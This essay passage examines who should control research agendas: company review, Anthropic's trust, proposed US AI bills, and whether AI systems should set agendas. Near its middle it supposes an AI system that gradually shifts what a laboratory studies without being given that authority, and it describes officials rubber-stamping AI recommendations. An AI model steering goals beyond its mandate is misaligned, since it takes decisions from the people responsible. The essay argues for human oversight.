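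Internal review is the quickest check on company research, since employees can see secret projects and stop them before outsiders hear of them. But executives can usually overrule the reviewers or change the rules. For example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a public statement that The Next Web reported in November.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has more independence. It does not choose projects itself, but it could help bring about a change of leadership, and new leaders could change the research agenda. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure, a single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

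Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger outside checks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Check | What it could compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Staff to change or stop a project | Executives can change the rules |
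| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirectly, a change of leadership | It does not choose projects |
| FRONTIER Act | A company to withhold a model the government blocks | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A company to get approval before releasing an advanced model | It focuses on release, which comes after much of the research |
| SAFE AI Act | A company to admit government evaluators, accept liability for some harms and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow | It is a discussion draft, and most measures would take 18 months to start |

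The SAFE AI Act would most directly affect which research companies pursue, because a limit on the growth of capabilities could stop a company from pursuing some projects. Liability could also change the research agenda, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to study how to prevent it. The perplexity-based limits that OpenAI's leaders discussed might work in a similar way, but they would be voluntary and so bind only the companies that accept them.

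These measures mostly give someone the power to stop research. A regulator might be able to block a dangerous model but not to make the company study rural triage instead.

### AI systems as directors of research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

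Leading a project is different from setting the agenda. If managers ask for a cheaper training method and Claude plans and runs the experiments, the managers still chose the goal. But an AI system that repeatedly decides which of fifty promising results to follow up can gradually change what a laboratory studies, even if nobody gives it authority over the agenda.

The best argument for giving AI the authority to decide is that it might choose better. It could read every proposal and consider people who never answer surveys, and it would have no career to advance. Heidari and Mohseni accept this for the sake of argument. They assume that AI does the core tasks of science better than people and consider an AI that understands human values perfectly.

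They still think people should decide which questions matter. In their view, people form their values partly by arguing about what to do, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered, and an AI that announced the right agenda would bypass the process by which a community decides what it cares about.

They compare this with an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, an AI might correctly predict that after a year of discussion the public would choose vaccine research over the clinic model, but the public would not yet have made that choice.

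The analogy is convincing about what a prediction can't do. An election gives the losers a reason to accept the result and lets voters take back the power they have given, while a forecast does neither. If forecasts replaced elections, people would also have less reason to inform themselves, and the AI would be predicting the result of a debate that never took place.

The analogy is less convincing as a description of how people choose research now, because citizens don't vote on whether to prioritize vaccines or clinic models. If an AI replaced a committee of twelve professors unknown to the public, citizens would lose no vote and might get a research agenda closer to what they want.

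Whether Heidari and Mohseni's call for wider deliberation answers this objection depends on the realistic alternative to the AI. A panel of patients with real power would have a better claim to decide than the AI, if the funder is prepared to set one up. But if the funder would otherwise leave everything to the same twelve professors, the argument from deliberation gives little reason to prefer them to the AI.

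The professors also have the advantage that people can question them, criticise them in public and replace them. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems have no reputation at stake and that a profession cannot sanction them as it does its members. A human decision also provides a check on an AI system's advice that doesn't depend on that system. Heidari and Mohseni leave open how people should share the direction of research with AI systems that could one day answer for their decisions.

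Their proposal would let AI suggest research agendas. People would set the standards for judging them, and a named person would answer for each question that researchers pursue. That person would need reasons they could state and real authority to say no. Communities could delegate routine choices and save full deliberation for the important ones. In an emergency, they could decide democratically to leave the investigation and the interpretation of its results wholly to AI, but people would still have to choose the goals.

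Officials have real authority over a decision only if they have time to judge it. An official who approves 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little to judge a project. The AI would in effect be making the decisions, even though the official signed them.

Trump's order also gives a named person the power to overrule experts. The main difference is that Heidari and Mohseni want people to override AI proposals openly, so that others can contest the decision. A research agenda's legitimacy depends not only on whether humans control it, but also on which humans do and whether they have to explain themselves.

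### One agenda or many

A country could try to settle these rival claims by adopting one research agenda through one public procedure. Everyone would know where to object, agencies would be less likely to fund the same study twice, and the same safety rules could apply to everyone. But a group that captured the procedure would control the whole agenda, and if a bad decision left a subject neglected, researchers would have nowhere else to seek support for it.

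Having many independent funders reduces this danger, since an unusual project needs support from only one of them. They can also keep supporting a subject when a new government loses interest in it, which is close to the protection Polanyi wanted for science as a whole.

Private funders raise their own problem of legitimacy. CSPO thinks that large-scale philanthropy can start to resemble "government without elections". CSPO approves of donors who help public institutions listen and learn, but objects to those who build the future they prefer before the public can discuss it. For example, the health service can still reject the clinic model after a foundation pays for one trial, but it has much less choice if the foundation has already equipped every rural clinic with the model.

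Having many funders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five funders each have an independent 30 per cent chance of overlooking a valuable line of research. The chance that all five will overlook it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If all five instead follow the same AI system's ranking, and that system has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that all five will overlook it is 30 per cent.

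Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence linking current AI tools to a narrower range of research topics, although better tools might correct this. They want funders to keep a wide range of questions open, and they favour open or publicly governed models so that a few companies' design choices don't determine which questions are easy to study.

The best arrangement is probably many funders working under common limits on serious risks. Legislatures have the strongest claim to set those limits, because the risks fall on everyone. Within those limits, the need for public involvement varies by project. CSPO observes that a project in theoretical mathematics doesn't need the same relationship with the public as a study of a community's health, and that the case for involvement grows with the risks and ethical conflicts.

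Independent research agendas already exist, more or less, for trials in clinics, which a government agency, a charity or a university can pay for. They hardly exist for the largest AI models, because only a few companies can afford to train such models. A government that wanted more independent agendas there would have to provide computing power as well as grants.
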